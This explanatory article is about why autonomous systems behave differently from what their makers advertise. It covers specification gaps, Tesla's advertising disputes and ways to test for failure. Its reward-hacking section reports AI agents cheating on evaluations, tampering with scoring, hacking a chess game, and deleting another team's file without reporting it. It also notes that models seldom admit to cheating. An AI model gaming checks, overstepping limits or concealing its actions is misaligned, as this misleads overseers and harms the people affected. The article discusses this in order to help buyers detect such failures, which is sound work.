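# The gap between the advertised and the actual behaviour of autonomous systems

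## What is promised, what is specified and what happens

The gap between the advertised and the actual behaviour of an autonomous system is the difference between what its maker claims it does and what people observe when they use it. Pilots, drivers, traders and doctors have all encountered it in machines that make some decisions on their own. So have users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Engineers study the gap as a safety problem, sociologists as a case of plans going wrong, and regulators as a question of whether products are sold honestly. These groups often use the same words to mean different things.

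### Automated, autonomous, adaptive

The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, a US military advisory committee, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system, such as a washing machine running its programme, follows prescriptive rules and cannot deviate from them. An autonomous system must be able to put together several courses of action and choose one that serves its goal, based on its information about the situation. A robot vacuum cleaner that works out which room to clean next, and how to get round a chair that was not there yesterday, is autonomous in a small way. The study acknowledges that no machine or person is strictly autonomous. In practice, an autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one.

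An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to data or experience. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act covers their product, treat autonomy and adaptiveness as separate dimensions. A driverless car can be autonomous without being adaptive if its software stays fixed between updates. A spam filter that learns from every message its owner marks is adaptive. Once a system has adapted, it may give a different result for the same input, so earlier test results may no longer describe its behaviour.

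The Commission also has a much lower threshold for autonomy than the Board. By its standard, a program that takes typed input and produces a recommendation nobody dictated already has "some degree of independence of action". The same product can therefore be autonomous by the Commission's standard and only automated by the Board's, so a buyer learns very little from the word "autonomous".

An autonomous system may operate in a complex adaptive environment, where many people, organisations and machines change their behaviour in response to one another. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a working paper on AI regulation, distinguishes complex systems from complicated ones. A complicated system may have thousands of parts, but an expert with enough information can still take it apart and predict what it will do. In a complex system, behaviour comes from the interactions between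 the parts, and the people involved keep adjusting to the technology and to the rules about it.

In commuter traffic, for example, a navigation app directs drivers down a quiet residential street. The street fills up, the residents ask the council for speed bumps, some drivers return to the main road, and a rival app starts recommending a different street. Nobody designed the resulting traffic pattern. Even if the engineers' route calculations are perfect, the app's journey times can be wrong, because they depend on how other drivers respond to the same advice.

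### Four descriptions of one product

It helps to distinguish between the promise to buyers, the written specification that engineers build from, the system's behaviour in tests, and its behaviour in use. Any two of these can differ, though people tend to talk as if they were all the same.

A specification never states in full what people intend a system to do. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between the intended and the specified function the "semantic gap". They trace it to three causes: the system's environment is too complex and changeable to describe completely; the system itself is complex and may keep changing as it interacts with the world; and people hand over decisions that used to rest on human judgement, which nobody had needed to spell out before.

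One of their two cases is AI Clinician, a program that advises intensive-care doctors on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because it only advises, it sits at the low end of what Burton and colleagues count as autonomy. The intention is to treat the patient and cure them. As specified, the program takes 48 variables from the electronic record, assigns the patient to one of 750 states, and recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For each treatment it selects no dose or one of four dose ranges, aiming for actions that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states. It uses only the patient's present state, not their history. Some fluid losses also never reach the electronic record, so the program may recommend more fluid for a patient any bedside doctor could see was already waterlogged. The semantic gap would remain even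 if an engineer built all of this without a mistake.

Testing introduces another gap. A direct trial would follow the program's advice for some patients, give others standard care, and compare the results. Burton and colleagues point out that such a trial is hard to arrange, practically and ethically, when following the advice might be dangerous. The developers instead used past records to estimate how the program's choices would have compared with the doctors' actual ones. To do so, they had to model the doctors as deciding, like the program, from the patient's present state alone, which doctors do not do. A good score in such a test is evidence about the program under that model, but it leaves open whether patients would do better.

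The other case is the automated car. Engineers who cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like can use machine learning to train a model on examples. Burton and colleagues warn that such a model might give an 83% probability that a pedestrian occupies part of a video frame. In the next frame, which a human could not tell apart from the first, it might rate the same object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. The engineers no longer have to specify the behaviour, but they have to show that what the model learned matches what they meant, and that may be no easier.

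Once a system is in use, its behaviour also depends on people who were left out of the test. Busy doctors may stop questioning a program that is usually right, so that a system meant to advise them is in effect making the decisions. Nurses control the drips and have some discretion. People walk and drive differently once there are automated cars on city streets. Burton and colleagues therefore expect engineers to keep amending the specification after release, as they learn how the system behaves outside the laboratory.

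Engineers mostly narrow the semantic gap by restricting what the system is meant to do. They keep the car to certain stretches of motorway in limited weather with no overtaking, or to a mapped district of a city, or they put a safety driver behind the wheel. Each restriction makes the specification more accurate, but it also moves the product further from the promise if the sales department goes on advertising a car that drives itself.

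A system that meets its specification may still not satisfy the buyer. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant can answer questions about a set of documents very accurately and still be no help to the department that bought it, because the documents are in the wrong format or the staff ask about something else.

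### The gap as a number

To measure the gap, someone has to state a claim about what the system does, under which conditions, how well, and with how much human help, and then compare that claim with how the system actually behaves.

$$\text{gap} = \text{claimed performance} - \text{observed performance}$$

Both figures must be in the same unit and refer to the same conditions. Suppose a maker claims that its delivery robot completes 95% of trips in dry weather without human help. If a customer counts 88%, the gap is 7 percentage points. If the customer counts 97%, the gap is minus 2 points, and the robot has done better than promised. For a quantity that should be low, such as errors, the subtraction is reversed. A negative gap can also cost money, because a customer who expects too little may keep paying people to watch a machine that does not need watching.

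Claims about autonomous systems most often leave out the human help. In 2016 the Defense Science Board relayed a forecast that cars able to drive themselves in limited circumstances, such as on the freeway in good weather, might be on the road in large numbers by 2017. By then carmakers had sold plenty of cars that could steer and brake on a motorway while the driver kept watch, but not large numbers that let the driver stop watching. The forecast was roughly right if cars that need a watchful driver count as driving themselves, and wrong if they do not. Its wording does not settle which reading to use.

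### Merton on consequences nobody expected

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, published by the American sociologist Robert Merton in 1936, is the classic account of why deliberate action produces unforeseen results. It predates the digital computer and is about people, so when applied to automation it concerns the people who design, buy and run the machines. Merton also warned against assuming that an unforeseen result must be bad, which is a more general form of the point about negative gaps.

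Ignorance comes first in Merton's list. People act on incomplete knowledge, partly because finding out more takes time and effort they cannot spare. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons to think that designers will never foresee everything. Engineers cannot prepare a car for a kind of vehicle that is invented after the car has left the factory. Developers skip unlikely events to save money. Customers take the product to places its makers never considered. The possible combinations of events grow exponentially, beyond what any testing tool can analyse. Attackers look for whatever the designers missed.

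Merton used "error" to mean mistakes in judging a situation or in choosing and carrying out a plan. He thought the most common error was to assume that what worked before will work again. A company makes this error if it moves a delivery robot from a flat suburb to a hilly old town and keeps the same settings.

He called the next source the "imperious immediacy of interest", by which he meant that people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. For example, a warehouse might automate its ordering to cut this year's wage bill without anyone asking which supplier errors the clerks had been quietly correcting.

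Basic values can have a similar effect, because people who feel bound to act in a certain way do not weigh the consequences at all. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose hard work and thrift built up the wealth that later undermined its austerity. Similarly, a hospital might be so committed to treating every patient alike that it forbids staff to override its software, which harms patients whose cases are unusual.

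Merton's last case is the public prediction that defeats itself because people respond to it. He thought this had happened to Marx, whose prediction of growing misery encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend. Similarly, when a navigation app reports that a side street is clear, drivers take it and the street fills up. More data on past traffic will not fix this, because the error comes from publishing the forecast.

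### Three explanations

Merton lists sources of the problem but doesn't say which matters most for machines or whether the problem is temporary. People who work on autonomous systems disagree about both questions.

Many engineers regard the gap as a sign of immature engineering. Burton and colleagues expect makers to relax the restrictions on automated cars step by step as evidence accumulates and the technology improves, although they doubt that anyone can fully specify an open environment such as a city. Marron and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that unforeseen events will always occur but deny that a machine must fail when one does. People cope with surprises all the time, they argue, and engineers can build in general rules, such as slowing down when the system cannot interpret what is happening. Under that rule, a car on a motorway would reduce its speed and a factory robot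 would stop. They think the field lacks a proper engineering foundation for dealing with the unexpected, and they want it to build one.

Others think the gap is a lasting property of complex systems. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook draws on hospitals, transport and power generation to argue that such systems always contain flaws, which are too many and too changeable for anyone to remove. The systems keep running because they have backups and people work around the faults. An accident requires several small failures to coincide. Better technology removes the familiar, frequent failures but often introduces rarer and worse ones. Cook considers safety a property of the whole system that cannot be bought as a component. If he is right, testing the machine alone leaves out much of what determines the result.

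The third camp blames overselling. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) by stating that deployed AI systems often do not work, and they also classify the ways these products fail. They argue that companies build them carelessly and promote them deceptively, while scholars, journalists and policymakers debate the ethics of products without first asking whether they function. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI Snake Oil*, the Stanford Social Innovation Review's extract from their book. A program estimated that an eighty-five-year-old American patient would be ready to leave care after seventeen days. On the seventeenth day she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the people who deploy such tools often mean well, since a care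 home that is paid by the day has a reason to keep its patients. But they object that predictive AI of this kind often does not work at all, and when it does not, the next version has no working product to improve on.

These views lead to different predictions about the next release. Someone who blames immaturity expects the gap on a given task to shrink. Someone persuaded by Cook expects that gap to shrink while another opens where nobody is measuring. A critic of overselling expects little change as long as the seller writes the claim and nobody else checks it. All three predictions could be right about different parts of the same product's record.

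### Why the question keeps coming back

Many of the companies that make these systems are, or want to be, agile, meaning that they work in short cycles and revise their plans and products after each one based on the results. Management scholars use the word more broadly. *How Organization Agility Produces Sustained Performance* (2024) describes agility as the way organisations adapt quickly to continuous disruption and change, and finds that theories of how it works sometimes conflict. A company can release new software every fortnight and still learn about new dangers more slowly than they arise. Some safety researchers call this mismatch the strategic agility gap.

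Short release cycles make it easier to find and correct a wrong claim, but they also make every measurement go out of date. If a company releases a new version every two weeks, a hospital that spends six months evaluating the product will finish with a report on software that the company has since replaced thirteen times. Most of those changes will be harmless. But Cook points out that serious accidents are rare, so several changes can be made before an accident happens, and by then it is hard to tell which change contributed.

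## Turning an advertised function into a claim that can be checked

Before a shop tries out a delivery robot, it has to know what to count, and advertisements seldom give enough detail to settle this. Someone has to rewrite the advertisement as a claim with five parts: function, operating conditions, measure and threshold, human help, and a baseline, meaning the result the shop would get without the product.

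### The five parts

The claim should describe the function as a result that an outsider can see. For example, a shop that uses a delivery robot can check whether a parcel reached the customer's door, but not whether the robot "understands its surroundings".

Operating conditions are the situations in which the maker says the system works, and they can change a score more than people expect. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%. Both figures are correct, but a company that plans to build its own software around the model may care more about the 100%, while the 70.3% is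 more relevant to one that will use the model as it comes. Anyone comparing Astra with a rival needs scores from the same setup, because otherwise part of the difference may come from the setups rather than the models.

The measure is what people count, and the threshold is the number at which the system passes. Much of the trouble comes from deciding which orders belong in the denominator. If the robot's software is allowed to refuse orders that look difficult, and refused orders are left out, the seller can raise the completion rate by letting it refuse more of them. The claim therefore has to specify whether a refused order counts as a failure.

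Human help covers everyone whose work the system needs, from the remote operator who steers it round roadworks to the shop assistant who sets it back on its wheels. If the claim leaves these people out, the buyer learns about them only when it has to pay them.

The baseline in a claim needs to be specified as carefully as the other parts. In 2018 Microsoft announced a program that it said translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* recounts that outside researchers soon disagreed. The program fell short when they judged whole documents, supplied context from nearby sentences or brought in expert translators. Whether a program is as accurate as humans therefore depends on which humans are used and how much of the text they can see.

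### An invented example

The product and figures in this example are invented. A company advertises a pavement robot that "delivers autonomously". A shop gets the company to agree to the following claim.

| Part | Claim for the robot |
|---|---|
| Function | Carries a parcel of up to 10 kg from the shop to the customer's door |
| Operating conditions | Mapped pavements within 2 km of the shop, 8 a.m. to 9 p.m., with no rain, snow, ice or wind above 40 km/h |
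| Measure and threshold | At least 95 of every 100 orders placed in those conditions arrive undamaged within 45 minutes; a refused order counts as a failure |
| Human help | A remote operator takes over on at most 5 of every 100 of those orders |
| Baseline | Bicycle couriers deliver 97 of every 100 orders within 45 minutes, in any weather |

During a trial month, customers place 1,200 orders, 200 of them in excluded weather. The robot delivers 950 of the other 1,000 on time and undamaged, so it meets the 95% threshold. But remote operators take over on 150 of those 1,000 orders, and 120 of these then arrive on time. The company promised at most 5 takeovers per 100 orders, and the shop counts 15. Without help, the robot delivers only 830 orders, or 83%, on time and undamaged.

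The shop also has customers on wet days. The robot delivered 950 of all 1,200 orders, about 79%, while the couriers would have delivered 1,164. The company can truthfully advertise 95%, and a critic can truthfully cite 83% or 79%.

A robot that needs three times the advertised help may still be worth buying, because it could save the shop a great deal of work. If a takeover lasts four minutes, 150 of them take ten hours of an operator's time. A courier who needs twenty minutes per delivery would spend about 317 hours on the same 950 parcels. The saving depends on the operator being able to do something else between calls and on couriers still being willing to work when it rains.

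### Questions from 283 failures

A claim can have all five parts and still be false, or describe a job that no machine could do. To find out how AI products fail, Raji and colleagues started from a database of over 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. In each, someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They labelled the cases by cause and merged the labels into four groups.

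| Group | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible |
| Engineering failures | Design failures; implementation failures; missing safety features |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues; failure under adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities |

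Journalists report newsworthy failures, so this collection is a poor basis for estimating failure rates. Its cases also predate the wide use of AI agents. The collection is more useful as a source of questions for buyers to ask sellers.

One way to check an advertised function is to ask whether the system's inputs contain enough information to support its output. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on predicting criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between a face and a crime is bias in who gets labelled a criminal. Raji and colleagues class this task as conceptually impossible. They class many predictive policing tools as practically impossible, because accurate records of when and where crimes happen do not exist. Victims report some crimes more than others, and police find more crime where they patrol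 more. Raji and colleagues concede that such arguments can rest on disputed premises, so a buyer who doubts that a task is possible may do better to ask for test results.

The main questions to ask about engineering failures are which mistakes the designers tried hardest to avoid and who can reverse the others. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to sit their English test in the UK. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration, lacked the expertise to validate these results but started cancelling visas anyway. Experts on the two sides of the dispute estimated error rates from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 accusations were false. Raji and colleagues treat this as a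 design failure because the process did far more to find cheats than to protect everyone else.

One example of bad implementation is a formula that the state of Idaho used to set support for people with disabilities. Its builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors before calculating anything. Officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result, so the appeals process did not work as a safeguard. A safety feature can also be missing from the device itself. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence with a wave, after finding that the sensor could also switch off the alarm by accident.

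A seller's tests before release can't cover everything customers will do, so a buyer should ask how the system handles the buyer's own material, including the bad material. In one year, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely. Raji and colleagues call this an unanticipated interaction, and they think the designers could have reduced it with warnings or error messages. Their example of poor robustness is a language model in Google's search engine that had trouble with the word "not". When asked what to do during a seizure, it returned a list of things to avoid. They also cite deliberate attacks in which people fool facial recognition with 3D-printed masks.

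Finally, the buyer should ask who does the work and which settings produced the advertised figure. The start-up ScaleFactor sold AI that could supposedly replace a small firm's accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that police should accept only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But Amazon had used 80% or 85% in its own promotional material, and the advice to set a higher threshold was in manuals that customers did not read. At least one police client did not know it needed to change the setting.

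### What drivers infer from a name

A product's name can also mislead, even when the maker publishes accurate instructions. Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and began selling Full Self-Driving Capability in 2016. Both systems steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, released a study of what such names suggest to people. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes the study's method, a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five systems, chosen at random. They gave each system's name but not its brand or any other information, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*.

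IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) reports that 48% of drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist", the name Audi and Acura used. The figures for keeping a foot away from the pedals were 37% and 25%. Cadillac's "Super Cruise" also reached 37% on that question, so Tesla's was not the only name that encouraged people to relax. Each name drew about 800 answers.

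Each driver heard names chosen at random, so the 27-point difference in willingness to let go of the wheel is good evidence that the name matters. It is weaker evidence about Tesla owners, who have more information than the name. The manual calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but the institute's president said that this message "clearly hasn't reached everybody", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019). A modest name does not solve the problem either, since a fifth of drivers would have let go of the wheel with Traffic Jam Assist.

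### The case against Tesla in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021. In July 2022 it filed two complaints accusing the company of making untrue or misleading statements. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022) quotes Tesla's website, which promised that all a customer would need to do was "get in and tell your car where to go". The website also stated that the features required active supervision and "do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the advertising and "does not cure the violation". In terms of the five parts, Tesla mentioned the human help in the disclaimer but left it out of the features' names.

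In December 2023 Tesla argued that the DMV had known about both names from the start and had approved them by doing nothing, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected its advertising, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports. By June 2024 its lawyers were also pointing to the many disclosures about supervision and saying that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, refused to dismiss the case at that stage.

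If "capability" means that the car will drive itself after some later update, the claim is almost impossible to check, because no journey a customer makes today can contradict it. A buyer who is promised this should ask for a date, and what happens to their money if the company misses it.

The judge heard the case in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision in November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, an article openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, quotes parts of it. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false, a name Tesla had long said was meant to evoke aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. But she held that Tesla had used the name's ambiguity to mislead, since a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant attention.

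Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that second name literally. The judge rejected this argument. She also rejected the argument about future capability, because Tesla had written its advertisements in the present tense. One described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Her evidence included surveys of people who had seen the marketing and a video that appeared to show a Tesla driving itself. The video stayed on the company's website for nearly four years, according to Johns (2025), *Tesla faces 30-day car sale ban for misleading use of 'Autopilot' branding*.

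The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) states that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before the DMV would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

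Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports that Tesla responded that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". The judge had to decide what a reasonable person would believe, and a lack of complaints is poor evidence of that, because a driver who wrongly thinks the car needs no supervision has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. Tesla's response would be a good answer to a claim for damages, and the judge declined to order compensation because the case had not established a measurable loss.

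In February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the DMV never proved that Californian consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing the warnings.

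European regulators also pressed Tesla over the name. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany had called the old name misleading. In the United States it is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

### What each buyer saw

A separate lawsuit by Tesla customers concerns the hardware. From October 2016, Tesla said on its website that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving, and the customers say this persuaded them to pay extra for software that does not work. Such a claim is hard to test while the software is unfinished, because the seller can always say that the next update will show what the hardware can do.

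In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the customers to sue as a group. Her reasons, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025), were that the question of whether the cars lacked the necessary sensors was common to all the buyers, and that Tesla had been unable to demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles. She also thought thousands of people had probably seen the statement, given Tesla's unusual way of advertising.

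The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out her order on 16 October 2026. The three judges held that the customers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the statement, and that there were too many individual questions about what each person saw before buying. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the case remains pending and that the ruling did not address the merits, so the court did not decide whether Tesla's statements about its hardware were true. The customers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

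A company that buys an autonomous system can avoid this argument by writing the five-part claim into the contract. Private customers can rarely negotiate a contract, but they can at least keep a dated copy of the advertisement.

### The Federal Trade Commission

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* explains that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a misleading claim about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim. The claim can be implied, for example by a design that suggests a function the product lacks. The FTC cannot formally impose fines under this power, but it often reaches settlements that allow fines for later violations.

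In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing, not much better than chance. According to the complaint, Workado had trained or adjusted the model to work well only on academic writing, yet marketed the tool for much broader use. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them.

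## Finding the situations in which the system will fail

Once a buyer has a claim precise enough to check, someone has to decide which situations to check it in. A shop that tests its delivery robot only on quiet, dry afternoons will learn little about how it will perform on the Saturday before Christmas. Some problems will arise as other people and machines adjust to the robot, but many come from the robot's own design, and a tester can look for those before the first customer places an order.

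### The literal-minded machine

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of the danger from literal-minded machines. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, the safety researcher David Woods (2025) applies the warning to AI agents. He describes a system that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the real one. When the two differ, actions that are right for the situation in the model may be useless or dangerous in the real situation.

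An automatic emergency brake can stop a car for an obstacle that isn't there. Sensors measure the road, software turns the measurements into a model of nearby cars and cyclists, a planner chooses an action, and the brakes carry it out. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection. If the software records that reflection as a stationary car, the planner responds correctly to the model by braking hard, and the driver behind sees a car stopping on an empty road. An engineer who examines only the planner will miss the error, because it is in the model.

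Rueß and Burton write the safety requirement for such a brake as

$$EB(S) \subseteq S$$

where *S* is the set of states that engineers know to be safe and *EB* is the braking manoeuvre. If the car starts in one of those states, braking must leave it in one of them. Engineers may manage to prove this, but the proof covers only the states in *S*, and it helps only if the car really is in the state its sensors report. Rueß and Burton add that the environment may shift after the designers have finished. The proof then remains valid while the car drives out of the conditions it covers.

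Ordinary software can fail in the same way. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) gives the example of a robot whose software received "infinity" as the angle for a joint, which made the joint spin dangerously. Checking that the value was within the joint's range would probably have prevented this, but someone had to anticipate an invalid value before they could add the check.

### Inputs unlike the training data

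Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because a program may encounter something unlike any of its training examples. Suppose engineers train a program to recognise road surfaces from examples of dry and wet roads. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an article on automated driving, considers a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles. This road lies between the two groups of examples, so the program may treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet, more or less arbitrarily. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both groups, so the program has no basis for any response.

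The damp road is the easier problem, since engineers who think of it can collect examples. The frozen road is harder because a program with only two possible answers will still give one of them, sometimes with a high probability. Unless the designers have added a way to recognise unfamiliar input, no one can tell from the output whether an answer is good or a guess.

A system can also fail on an input that looks familiar to a person. For example, a model might recognise a pedestrian in one video frame and take them for a road sign in the next. Rueß and Burton note that attackers have fooled some neural networks, the kind of program behind most image recognition, by altering a single pixel. A buyer therefore can't assume that a system will handle an image correctly because it looks ordinary. It is more useful to ask the maker how many training examples came from each kind of weather, time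 of day and place, and to start testing in the conditions with few examples.

### Reward hacking

A system can perceive its surroundings correctly and still fail because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want, so a program can earn it without doing what they want. This is called reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

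In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI describe the classic example, an agent they trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. People who play it try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent steered into a lagoon and went round in circles, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

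AI agents now do similar things in ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of the range, up to 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

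Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, according to Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

These rates are good enough to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not neighbours on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Other tests give very different figures, because the rate also depends on the task and the instructions:

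- Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs. The earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs.
- Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated.
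- MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research institute that warns about AI risk, cites a finding by the evaluator METR. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

So a low rate on somebody else's tasks is encouraging but does not settle how an agent will behave on the buyer's.

Reward hacking also inflates test scores, because runs in which the agent cheats can be counted as successes. MIRI describes an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Buyers should expect a lower success rate than the benchmark score on new problems, which have no known solution to retrieve.

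Asking the agent whether it cheated does not work well. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in its tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses them. A buyer can do the same on a small scale, for instance by leaving a file of answers within the agent's reach and logging whether the agent opens it. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcut, though an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

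### Robust yet fragile

Engineers usually find out which disturbances are common and design against them. This makes the system work better most of the time, but can make it work worse when something uncommon happens. Such a system is called "robust yet fragile".

Around 2000 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle studied the effect in a model of forest fires. Sparks fall more often in some parts of the forest than in others. To save as much timber as possible, the designer puts firebreaks close together where sparks are likely and far apart elsewhere. The forest then withstands the expected sparks very well, but if the pattern of sparks changes, one fire can destroy a great deal of timber.

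A smaller forest with invented numbers shows why. A river splits a row of 120 trees, with 60 to the west and 60 to the east. A spark burns every tree between one gap and the next, and the owner can afford four narrow gaps. In the past, 95% of sparks landed in the west.

| Position of the four gaps | Average loss per spark if 95% land in the west | Average loss per spark if half land in the west |
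|---|---|---|
| Two in each half | 20 trees | 20 trees |
| All four in the west | 14.4 trees | 36 trees |

With all four gaps in the west, a western spark burns 12 trees and an eastern one burns 60. The average is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 60 = 14.4 trees, the lowest possible with four gaps. An inspector who tests the design against past weather will correctly conclude that it beats the even spacing, but it does worse if more than one spark in six lands in the east.

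In 2010 David Alderson and Doyle argued that people should call a system robust only with respect to a particular property and a particular set of disturbances. The same system can be fragile with respect to another property or other disturbances. A buyer who is told that a robot is robust therefore has to ask which disturbances it can withstand and which of its functions keep working when they occur.

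Woods goes further and lists "robust yet fragile" among the results behind his view that messiness is "conserved" when people try to improve a system. The forest example does not fully support that view. An owner with the resources for eight gaps would lose only 12 trees per spark on either side of the river. More resources can therefore reduce the exposure, although everything would still burn if the wind were strong enough to carry fire across the gaps.

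### Doyle's Catch

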